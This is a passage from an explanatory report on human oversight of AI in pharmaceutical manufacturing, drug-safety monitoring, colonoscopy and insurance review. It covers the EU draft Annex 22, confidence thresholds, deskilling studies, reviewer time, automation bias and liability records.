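A deterministic model gives the same output for the same input, so a regulatory inspector can rerun a test and get the result that the company reported. However, two photographs of the same vial are different inputs if the light has changed slightly, so the model may accept the vial once and reject it a minute later. It may also make the same mistake every time. A developer can reduce an LLM's randomness through its settings, but this alone wouldn't bring the LLM within the draft's scope, because the draft excludes LLMs by name.

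Whether an application is critical depends on what the software does. IFPMA's *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing*, from the international association of research-based drug companies, lists drafting reports and searching past records as uses of generative AI in which trained people review the output. Suppose an LLM summarises a batch's deviations for the Qualified Person and leaves out a night when the cold store was too warm. The company might call the summary non-critical because she still decides whether to release the batch, but the omission could lead her to release a spoiled one. The draft defines critical applications by their "direct impact" on patients, product quality or data integrity, but doesn't say how direct the impact of such a summary would be.

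### Testing a model before it inspects anything

Much of the human judgement that the draft requires comes before the model is used. An expert in the manufacturing process has to describe what the model will do and which inputs it will receive, including rare ones. The expert also sets the results that the model must achieve. The company approves the description and the required results before the test starts, so nobody can relax the requirements after seeing how the model performed.

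Test data must be independent of the data used to build the model. The company can collect the test data after training, or set part of its data aside beforehand and restrict access to it. Staff who have seen the test data should not train the same model. If a small company can't keep the roles apart, someone who has seen the test data may work on training only alongside a colleague who hasn't. The final test should not normally include vials that a developer photographed for training, because the model might recognise a particular scratch in the glass.

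The test must also include enough examples of each kind of defect. If a model misses 10% of hairline cracks and the test contains only ten cracked vials, the model has a 35% chance of catching them all and appearing perfect. With 50 cracked vials, that chance falls to about 0.5%.

The draft's section on explainability serves a similar purpose. During testing, the system should record which input features contributed to each decision, where applicable with a tool such as a heat map, and people should review these features before they approve the results. For example, if every cracked vial in the training photographs stood on a scratched tray, the model might have learned to reject scratched trays. It could still score well on similar photographs, but a heat map that highlights the tray would expose the problem. IFPMA suggests that it might be enough in manufacturing to understand what an output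 means in its context, without knowing why the model produced it. That would be a weaker safeguard here, because the meaning of "reject" is clear even when the model bases its decision on the tray.

Finally, a model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, Drapeau (2026) points out that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the people who do the work now. Organisations would need that rate to show that a model is no worse.

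### Defects that the inspectors never see

Some jurisdictions require manufacturers to inspect every filled injectable product, according to IFPMA. Conventional inspection software often rejects many good vials, which people then have to re-inspect. Models that learn from images can reduce these false rejects and give each verdict a confidence score. Under the draft, companies should consider having the model return "undecided" when the score is very low, and they set the threshold themselves.

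In this invented example, a model inspects 10,000 vials, 100 of which are defective, and sends the 2% it classifies with low confidence to a human inspector.

| Model's verdict | Good vials | Defective vials | Who looks at them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 9,730 | 10 | Nobody |
| Undecided | 165 | 35 | An inspector |
| Reject | 5 | 55 | Nobody |
| Total | 9,900 | 100 | |

If the inspector recognises 80% of defects, she finds 28 of the 35 in her tray and passes seven. The company also releases ten defective vials that she never sees because the model classified them as good with high confidence, which brings the total to 17. Better lighting, more time or a second inspector could catch at most the seven she passes.

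A clinician may take a withheld prediction as reassurance, but here an inspector examines any vial the model can't classify confidently. The main risk is a defective vial that the model confidently scores as good. For example, a new supplier's rubber stoppers might shed pale fibres that were absent from the training images, and the model might classify the fibres as reflections and pass the vials. The company could raise the confidence threshold so that 4% of vials go to the inspector, which would double the inspector's work. But the extra vials would be those with the next-lowest confidence scores, and might not include any with fibres.

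A good overall result can hide this. Suppose 12 of the 100 defective vials contain fibres, and eight of these are among the ten that the model confidently accepted. Inspectors who examined every vial by hand would find about 80 of the 100 defects, including about ten of the 12 fibres. The model and the inspector together find 83 defects, so the new process looks slightly better, but it finds at most four of the fibres.

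Two parts of the draft could prevent this. It says companies should divide the inputs into subgroups where relevant, for instance by type and severity of defect, and may set separate criteria for each. This helps with fibres only if somebody thought to list them. The draft also requires a company to assess any change to the objects a model inspects and decide whether to retest the model. The new stoppers would be such a change, but the company would know to assess them only if whoever approved the supplier knew that the inspection model depended on them.

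The company could also have people inspect a random sample of accepted vials. If they took 200 of the 9,740, they would have a 19% chance of drawing at least one of the ten defective vials. Over 20 similar batches, the chance would rise to about 98%, but by then the company might have released most of those batches. Putting vials with known defects through the machine is quicker, but it only tests for types of defect that staff already know about.

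### Less testing in exchange for closer review

The draft allows a company to test a model less if a human operator makes the decision and the model only contributes to it. In return, the description of the model's intended use has to include the operator's responsibility, and the company should monitor the operator's training and "consistent performance" as it would for any manual task. The company must also keep records of the review. Depending on how critical the process is and how much testing the model has had, the operator may have to review or test every output.

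An inspector who takes five seconds per vial needs about 17 minutes to examine the 200 undecided vials. If the company had too little evidence to let the model accept vials alone, she would have to examine all 10,000, which would take almost 14 hours. Testing the model properly may well take less work. Using human review in place of that evidence makes more sense for infrequent decisions, such as a few deviation reports a day.

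The clause is sound in principle, because a review that replaces a test should itself be tested. But "consistent" is a poor choice of word, since an inspector could be consistent by approving everything. The company needs to measure how many wrong outputs the inspector catches while working with the model. Someone who finds 80% of defects unaided may find fewer when the screen shows "accept", just as mammogram readers found fewer cancers when the AI left them unmarked.

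Drug manufacturers already test people and equipment together. Drapeau explains that a company checks a sterile filling line by replacing the drug with a growth medium and having operators carry out all their usual tasks. A clean room can't make up for an operator's poor technique, and the test fails if either the room or the technique is inadequate. A company could test AI-assisted review in the same way, by planting invented references or altered facts in realistic documents and counting how many the reviewer finds under normal time pressure.

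Even a careful reviewer who checks AI outputs one at a time may miss an error that is visible only across many cases. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a column by the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes a client whose AI tool read deviation reports and proposed a risk level for each. The quality team approved every classification, and each looked reasonable. A periodic review then showed that the tool had rated every deviation at one site as medium or low. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, whereas this site packaged them. It gave lower ratings to reports that lacked words such as "sterile", and some of those deviations should have been rated high risk.

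This is one consultant's account and gives no counts, but a hypothetical example shows why the pattern was easier to find than the individual errors. Suppose other sites rate 15% of their deviations as high risk. A reviewer could not tell from one "medium" rating at the packaging site that anything was wrong. But if that site's deviations were equally serious, the chance of 60 in a row without a high rating would be less than one in 10,000. Packaging deviations may be less serious, so the figure would only be a reason to reread the reports. After the review, the client required a formal change and an assessment before anyone used the tool at a site it had not been trained on.

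American regulators went further in one respect in April 2026, when FDA sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI to create specifications, procedures and production records. According to National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), the letter requires an authorised member of the company's quality unit to review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". The letter doesn't specify how thorough the review must be. The article suggests that companies could review less as evidence of a tool's reliability grows, much as in the European draft, but notes that staff who may be held responsible for violations have little reason to take that risk.

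### The dispute over excluding language models

The consultation on Annex 22 drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA's notes of a 4 February meeting between regulators and industry (EMA, 2026). Industry associations asked for a more flexible approach that could allow LLMs even in critical GMP applications if a robust framework matched the controls to the risk, but the regulators took no position.

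IFPMA calls the draft prescriptive and restrictive. It points out that the EU's annexes are regulation rather than guidance, and that other countries may adopt the text through PIC/S. It believes regulators should first use existing rules on quality risks and computer systems, and add new ones only for hazards those rules do not cover. IFPMA also suspects that regulators may hold digital tools to a higher standard than people because the tools are less familiar.

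Drapeau also compares LLMs with employees to argue that variable output alone does not justify a ban. Two employees may draw different conclusions from the same facts, and so may one employee on different days. Manufacturers manage this variation through training, procedures and monitoring, without expecting people to be deterministic. The comparison is limited, however, because a supplier may alter an LLM overnight without telling its customers, whereas a company knows when it replaces an employee.

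Drapeau himself thinks that LLMs fit badly with four of the draft's controls:

- **Independent test data.** A company can't inspect everything an LLM learned from, so it can't show that its test cases, or near copies of them, were absent.
- **Explainability.** An LLM can write a plausible reason for its answer that doesn't describe how it reached it.
- **Confidence.** The probability an LLM assigns to its words is not the probability that they are true, so a threshold may let fluent errors through.
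- **Control of changes.** When a supplier hosts the model, the manufacturer may be unable to freeze it or even to notice an update.

Some of these problems have partial solutions. The draft accepts test data collected after training, so a company could use deviation reports written after the LLM's release, as long as the supplier doesn't update the model with them. A manufacturer could also run a fixed version of the model on its own computers. The problems with explanations and confidence are harder to solve, and they matter most for human review. If the model can't reliably flag its doubtful answers, reviewers must check every answer, and convincing explanations make the errors harder to spot.

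EMA has not published a full justification for the exclusion, but its questions to outside experts indicate its concerns. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the page for a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, mentions hallucinations, incorrect recommendations, fabricated data, and applications in which a fault would be hard to detect but could seriously affect patients. The workshop was to consider guardrails, which are controls that restrict a model or screen its output. EMA asked how much human oversight would still be needed with guardrails, and whether some critical decisions would be unsafe to leave to any combination of the two.

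Experts presented their views on the first day of the workshop, and the group drafting the annex reviewed those views in private on the second. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from the drug industry's European federation and two professional associations as leaders of all six topics. These speakers probably know the factories well, but they also represent many of the people who want the rule relaxed, so the evidence behind their proposals deserves close attention. EMA expects the workshop to produce a report.

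In February, EMA expected to publish the final Annex 22 by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, put publication in early 2027. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target for sending the final text to the Commission. As of 4 November 2026, Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft. The exclusion of LLMs therefore remains a proposal, though manufacturers can plan around it.

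### From a reported side effect to a warning

Some of a medicine's harms become apparent only after release, when it reaches patients who may differ from those in its trials. In pharmacovigilance, staff assess reports of suspected side effects, first individually and then together. These reports may come from doctors, patients or published articles.

Suppose a doctor reports in a letter that a 70-year-old woman's kidneys failed four days after she started an antibiotic. The letter also mentions that the woman had been vomiting and was taking ibuprofen, a painkiller that can harm the kidneys. Someone has to recognise the letter as a report of a side effect, judge how urgent it is, enter its details in a database, check for duplicates and assess whether the antibiotic caused the kidney failure.

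In February 2026, EMA listed seven emerging uses of AI in European regulators' work. The table pairs each use with a judgement that software could inform but a person would still have to make.

| Use of AI | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|
| Screening articles for reports of individual patients | Whether the articles that the software discarded really contain none |
| Triaging serious reports | Whether an event that sounds mild was dangerous for this patient |
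| Extracting data from reports | Whether the database entry matches the original account |
| Helping to adjudicate cases | Whether the drug, the illness or something else caused the event |
| Finding drug reactions in health records | Whether a record shows a reaction or a symptom of the disease under treatment |
| Monitoring articles for new risks | Whether a finding is strong enough to investigate |
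| Searching earlier reviews of possible risks | Whether an old conclusion still holds |

An early mistake can mislead the person who makes a later judgement. If the software that reads the doctor's letter leaves out the ibuprofen, an assessor who sees only the database entry will overestimate the likelihood that the antibiotic was the cause. The assessor needs the original letter as well as the extracted fields, and may also need to phone the doctor to ask whether the patient's kidneys recovered after she stopped taking the antibiotic.

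Triage has the same weakness as the confidence threshold for vials, because it can determine which reports people examine. Suppose 200 of 1,000 reports describe serious events, and the software labels ten of these as not serious. If staff check every report labelled serious and one in ten of the others, they will find on average only one of the ten mistakes. Using the labels only to decide which reports staff read first would be safer, because staff would still read the mislabelled reports, though later.

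EMA gives no error rates for any of these uses. To judge a triage tool, a company would need to know how many serious reports it missed, as well as how much time it saved.

No single report can show that a drug causes kidney failure more often than expected, so analysts look for a signal, a pattern across reports that deserves investigation. One simple method is to compare the proportion of reports that mention a problem for one drug with the proportion for other drugs. For example, a database might hold 400 reports about an antibiotic, of which 20 (5%) mention kidney failure, and 100,000 reports about other drugs, of which 1,000 (1%) do.

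(20 ÷ 400) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 100,000) = 0.05 ÷ 0.01 = 5

Kidney failure is thus five times as common among reports about the antibiotic. If eight of the 20 kidney failure reports were duplicates, the corrected figure would be 12 of 392 and the ratio about three. If the software had instead recorded half of the 20 as "abnormal blood test", the ratio would be 2.5 and might attract less attention. The person checking each of those entries could find it acceptable, as happened with the packaging site's deviations.

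A high ratio of kidney failure reports for an antibiotic doesn't show that the drug is harmful. Doctors may give it mostly to very sick patients whose kidneys would have failed anyway, or a news story may have prompted more people to report the problem. A person has to weigh these explanations and decide whether to investigate further, warn doctors or do nothing for now.

European regulators seem more open to LLMs in drug safety monitoring than in critical manufacturing steps. EMA reports that a group under its safety committee is working with the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, a Swedish centre for drug safety, to explore their use. The difference makes some sense, because staff can reread an original report if a model summarised it badly, but they can't take back an injection from a contaminated vial. The argument is weaker for a model that discards reports, and weaker still if its errors delay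 a warning about a widely used drug.

The EU has no dedicated guidance on AI in pharmacovigilance yet. In its notes, EMA describes the CIOMS report, the source of the earlier definitions of human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop, as an important foundation for future guidance. The agency plans a set of questions and answers, which it can revise as experience grows, and expects to consult the public in the second quarter of 2027. It surveyed regulators and companies about what to cover, and in the early results human oversight ranked as the most critical topic. Companies have also asked for templates, checklists and worked examples. Regulators replied that very detailed rules may not be feasible because so much depends on context. Without such rules, each company would have to decide how many of the reports its software sets aside should be read by a person, and defend that decision.

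## The reviewer's competence, authority and responsibility

After a company decides which reports a person must read, it has to choose the reviewer. Her review counts only if she has competence, authority and responsibility. Competence means that she can judge the case herself. Authority means that she may refuse the AI's output without penalty and has time to find out whether she should. Responsibility means that she answers for the result.

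Suppose the antibiotic program again suggests the standard dose for the thin 80-year-old whose record lists his old weight. Three people see the order, but none of them has the competence, authority and responsibility to review it properly. A pharmacist with 20 years' experience can tell that the dose is too high for a man of his build, but the hospital lets her hold only the orders that the program has flagged, and she is not responsible for the rest. A newly qualified doctor has time to check the order and may change any order, but he has never learned that this drug builds up in patients with weak kidneys, and his supervisor is responsible for his prescribing. The supervisor, a surgeon who rarely uses the drug, signs the order from another building as the last of 60, and her department reprimands doctors who fall behind.

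The pharmacist can recognise the error but has no authority to stop it. The junior doctor has that authority but not the competence to recognise the error, and only the surgeon, who has neither, is responsible. The hospital can therefore show three reviewers and a signature even though no one could both recognise and stop the error. Letting the pharmacist hold any order, and making her answerable for those she releases, would probably protect the patient better than adding a fourth reviewer.

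### Unaided skill after working with AI

Reviewers may lose competence if software does part of their work every day. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. AI can help by marking suspicious growths on the screen.

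Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The examination date then determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 examinations after its introduction. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

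| | Examinations | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, about as often as before, but these were too rare for a firm comparison.

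In the later period, detection was 2.9 percentage points higher with AI than without it. Detection with AI was still 3.1 points below the doctors' own earlier rate, though that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had already become used to it and did worse without it.

Workload is a strong rival explanation. The centres performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795, because Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time. Budzyń and colleagues had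 no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether the doctors hurried.

The patients also changed. Their median age was three years lower in the second period, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of all patients. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, which chance alone would tend to produce if those initial rates were unusually high for them.

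The detection rate with AI is a further reason for doubt. In 20 earlier trials, AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. A similar gain in Poland would have brought the rate to about 36% if nothing else had changed, but it was only 25.3%. Busier days, different patients, or doctors who had become less attentive on all days could have lowered detection both with and without AI.

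Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Patients examined without AI are no better off if the cause is habit, but a hospital could probably correct a habit faster than retrain its doctors.

### Later studies in Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. (Polyps include adenomas and other growths.)

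| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did clearly worse after it stopped using the AI. However, the 95% confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it would not show a decline in finding them.

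The two studies may not conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If doctors look less carefully because they expect help, they may recover once that help is permanently removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary.

A Japanese study is closer to the Polish arrangement, because its hospital had AI in only half of its examination rooms. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports on 4,712 matched patients over three years and found no decline in performance in examinations without AI. But doctors gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. Sánchez, whose review appeared after the Norwegian trial, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. This evidence justifies monitoring unaided performance, but it only weakly supports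 the claim that AI makes doctors worse.

### Skills that trainees never acquire

A hospital can measure a doctor's loss of skill against her earlier record, but a trainee who has always worked with AI has no record of working without it, so she may seem competent until the software fails.

An American study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies shows why this could go unnoticed. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at veterans' hospitals that received AI and fell slightly at others. An editorial published with the study warned that the AI could become a crutch that hides trainees' lack of skill until the AI is removed. The study did not test this, because it measured what doctors found when the AI was available.

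The Norwegian trial provides only weak evidence that AI may slow learning. The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, almost none of the gain remained once they stopped using it. They might have been expected to improve anyway over the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases. Either they had already reached their usual level or the AI slowed their learning. The trial had no group that trained without AI, and three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. All seven had also done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so it provides little evidence about beginners.

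The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has proposed a remedy in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*. It covers what doctors should know before adopting AI, their core training and what they must do to stay competent. The curriculum comes from a formal expert consensus process, which is weaker evidence than a trial showing that doctors who follow it keep their skills. Budzyń and colleagues suggested explanations and cognitive forcing but did not test either.

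Regular work without AI may not be enough to maintain doctors' skills. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their later examinations unaided, and their detection rate fell anyway. If AI caused the fall, they may have needed feedback on what they were missing as well as practice. A hospital could give them their unaided detection rates, but a decline would take time to show. By chance alone, a doctor whose true rate is 28% can find adenomas in about 20 to 37 of 100 patients, so a real drop to 22% could easily escape notice. Combining several doctors' results would reveal it sooner.

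### Seconds per case in a review queue

A competent reviewer can still lack the time to use her skill. American health insurers process more than five billion claims a year. Knight reports that, according to a June 2026 piece in *The Lancet*, the human in the loop is often a symbolic reassurance rather than a substantive protection.

Knight gives no review times, but a simple formula shows what is possible:

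minutes per case = number of reviewers × minutes each has ÷ number of cases

Suppose ten reviewers at an insurer each have seven hours a day, and its software sends them 3,000 recommendations.

10 × 420 ÷ 3,000 = 1.4 minutes, or 84 seconds

If the reviewers spend ten minutes on each of the 300 most complex cases, they have 1,200 minutes left for the other 2,700, or about 27 seconds each. That is enough time to read a recommendation and its confidence score, but hardly enough to open the patient's record and form an opinion.

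Arizona's HB 2175 would make this impossible for some of the cases, because it requires a medical director to review individually each denial made on grounds of medical necessity. The law covers refusals to pay a claim or to authorise treatment in advance. Software may still gather the data, apply rules, flag conflicts and recommend a denial. If 150 of the 3,000 recommendations were denials of this kind, one medical director working seven hours would have 2.8 minutes for each. If a proper review took 12 minutes, the insurer would need 30 hours of directors' time a day, or five directors instead of one.

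The requirements Knight describes do not include a minimum review time. An insurer could therefore keep its single director and claim that he judges every case independently, although 2.8 minutes per denial would be evidence against that claim. The insurer could also save time by approving more treatments, since the law does not require this review for approvals.

Knight prefers what a World Economic Forum article calls a "human-in-command" model, in which people set the rules, approve changes to them and judge the exceptions, while software handles the clear cases. The same ten reviewers could then spend 14 minutes on each of the 300 complex cases. Nobody would look at the other 2,700, which may be no worse than reviewing each for 27 seconds. The insurer could test this by planting errors among the simple cases and counting how many the reviewers catch in 27 seconds per case. If they catch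 almost none, the insurer would lose little by moving them to the complex cases, though it would still have to audit a sample of the simple ones.

### The cost of saying no

Giving reviewers enough time does not help if they expect trouble for overruling the AI. Allan Tucker of Brunel University of London told the Science Media Centre that an expert may find it less risky to agree with an AI than to overrule it and have to defend that decision if something later goes wrong.

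A hospital can create the same pressure without threatening anyone. Suppose a pharmacist has 84 seconds per order. Accepting a dose takes one click, but refusing it means filling in a two-minute form and phoning the doctor. Every refusal then takes time from at least one other patient, so on a busy day she will refuse only the most obvious errors. The hospital may have meant the form only to collect useful reasons. It could remove much of the pressure by shortening the form, allowing extra time for refusals and asking for reasons in a random sample of acceptances too.

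Managers could also misuse figures on how often each reviewer overrides the software. A target of fewer than 2% overrides would penalise a pharmacist who happened to review a bad batch of advice. With a minimum of 5%, she could meet the target by rejecting correct doses. Measuring how reviewers respond to known errors avoids both problems.

### Liability for the signature

Many people would nonetheless hold the clinician who signs responsible for the result. Their argument can be set out in steps:

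1. A person who authorises a treatment should be liable for harm that she could have prevented with reasonable care.
2. The clinician who signs authorises the treatment, because the software's advice has no effect without her signature.
3. She is able to judge the advice and free to refuse it.
4. With reasonable care, she would have noticed the error.
5. Therefore, she should be liable for the harm.

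Holding the reviewing doctor responsible has practical advantages. The patient knows who is accountable, whereas software cannot apologise, pay compensation or lose a licence. A doctor who may be liable also has a reason to look at the patient before signing off on the software's recommendation.

The argument is weakest in its third and fourth premises, which assume competence and authority. The surgeon who signed the old man's order, the last of 60, did not know the drug and had little time to look it up. Her signature satisfies the second premise, but that alone does not make her careless. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it,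 while the organisations that built and installed the system escape blame.

The objection does not excuse every reviewer. A doctor who had ten minutes, knew the drug and stood beside the patient had a lot of control, and calling her a moral crumple zone would only hide her carelessness. She would also have less reason to check if the hospital always paid the damages and never asked what she had done. But liability can improve behaviour only where the person could have behaved differently, and it does not give an insurer's reviewer more than 27 seconds to check.

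Liability can even encourage the wrong behaviour. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel legally compelled to follow up marks they doubted. If courts accepted agreement with the software as a defence, doctors would have a reason to agree with its errors. If courts blamed doctors whenever they followed advice that proved wrong, doctors might reject good advice or order needless tests. Courts would avoid both incentives by asking whether the doctor made the checks the case called for. By that standard, the pharmacist who checked a dose against a mixed-up blood sample did nothing wrong, even though the dose was too high.

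Responsibility can also be divided according to what each party controlled. For the thin man's dose, the provider decided whether the screen showed the date his weight was recorded. The hospital decided whether nurses weighed new patients and how many orders the surgeon had to sign. The surgeon decided whether to sign an order she could not judge. All three might share responsibility, but each can blame the other two while the patient waits for compensation. A rule that the hospital compensates him first and then recovers the others' shares would spare him that dispute, though the hospital would need contracts that let it recover those shares.

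### Awareness of automation bias in EU law

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the EU's AI Act divides duties unevenly between provider and deployer. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to enable its human overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Yet the bias arises where the deployer uses the system, and the provider does not control many of its causes, such as workload, training and the work environment.

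Article 26 requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This comes close to the first two conditions for a review that counts, but the article doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read the two articles together, which would also require a hospital to act on the causes of automation bias that it controls. Until a court or a technical standard confirms that reading, a hospital could argue that awareness of the bias is the provider's responsibility.

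Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider cannot meet the duty just by notifying users, because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective. On their reading, it would not be enough to add a line to the antibiotic program's manual saying that users tend to trust automated advice too much. The Australian students who obeyed false drug warnings had received a similar caution, and it did not protect them.

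Laux and Ruschemeier note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, although people can also distrust algorithms that are more accurate than they are. This emphasis could also lead designers to encourage too much distrust. A cautious provider might display "this dose may be wrong" beside every recommendation. That would help it show that it had warned users, but the hospital and its patients would bear the consequences when pharmacists rejected correct doses. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, cover all the relevant biases, and bind both provider and deployer.

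Enforcement would be hard under either reading. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single wrong approval seldom proves bias, since the same doctor might have made the same mistake alone. Proving bias would normally require evidence from many decisions or an experiment, which few courts could order at reasonable cost. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses who examine the conditions of the review, such as what the hospital told the reviewers and how quickly they approved each case.

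Under data protection law, a decision may count as automated even if a person signs it. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about credit scores from the German company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the final decision on a loan rested decisively on the automated score, even though a person at the bank could decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the data protection rules. An insurer whose reviewers approve denials in 27 seconds would be a likely example.

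### Records that show who could have prevented the harm

Responsibility can be divided by control only if someone can establish afterwards what each party knew and could do. Knight says that most American insurers can produce a log entry showing that a person looked at a case, but far fewer can show the data, rules and recommendation as they stood at the time. Suppose an insurer denies a scan in March, changes its policy in June and faces an appeal in September. If it has kept only the current policy, it can't show which rule the reviewer applied or whether the denial was correct when it was made. The problem is real, even though Knight writes for a software company that may profit from demand for better records.

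A log of inputs, software version, advice and final order is enough to investigate a technical fault. Tracing responsibility also requires evidence about the reviewer and her circumstances.

| What an investigator needs to know | What the record should contain | Entry for the thin man's dose |
|---|---|---|
| What did the program know? | Inputs with their dates and sources | 80 kg, recorded 14 months earlier |
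| Which rules applied? | Versions of the software, guideline and local settings | Version 4.2, with no limit on the age of a weight |
| What did the reviewer see? | The screen as it appeared, and what she opened | Standard dose; date of weight hidden in a submenu that she did not open |
| Could she judge the case? | Her role and relevant training | Surgeon, no training on this drug |
| Could she have refused? | Her permissions, workload and time on the case | Full permission; 60th order of the session; 9 seconds |
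| What did she decide, and why? | Her decision and any reason she gave | Accepted, no reason |
| Who set these conditions? | Names of those who approved the settings, staffing and workload | Head of pharmacy, head of surgery |

A record of only the inputs, the rules and the decision would show that a doctor approved a wrong dose. The other four rows also show that the provider put the crucial date in a submenu and that the hospital assigned 60 orders to someone without the right training.

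Some of these entries are easy to misread. Nine seconds may be enough for a pharmacist who knows the patient but far too short for a surgeon who doesn't. A reviewer can also leave a case open for five minutes while she answers the phone. Review times are more informative across many cases. If a reviewer approved 200 orders in a row in under ten seconds each, including several with obvious errors, she was probably not checking them. The hospital that scheduled those orders had the same figures and could have acted before anyone was harmed.

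Reviewers may object to such close monitoring, with some reason. If they expect managers to use the times against them, they may keep each case open long enough to appear to have read it, and the record will then be worthless as evidence. A hospital could reduce this risk by using the times to set workloads and opening individual records only after an incident or a complaint.
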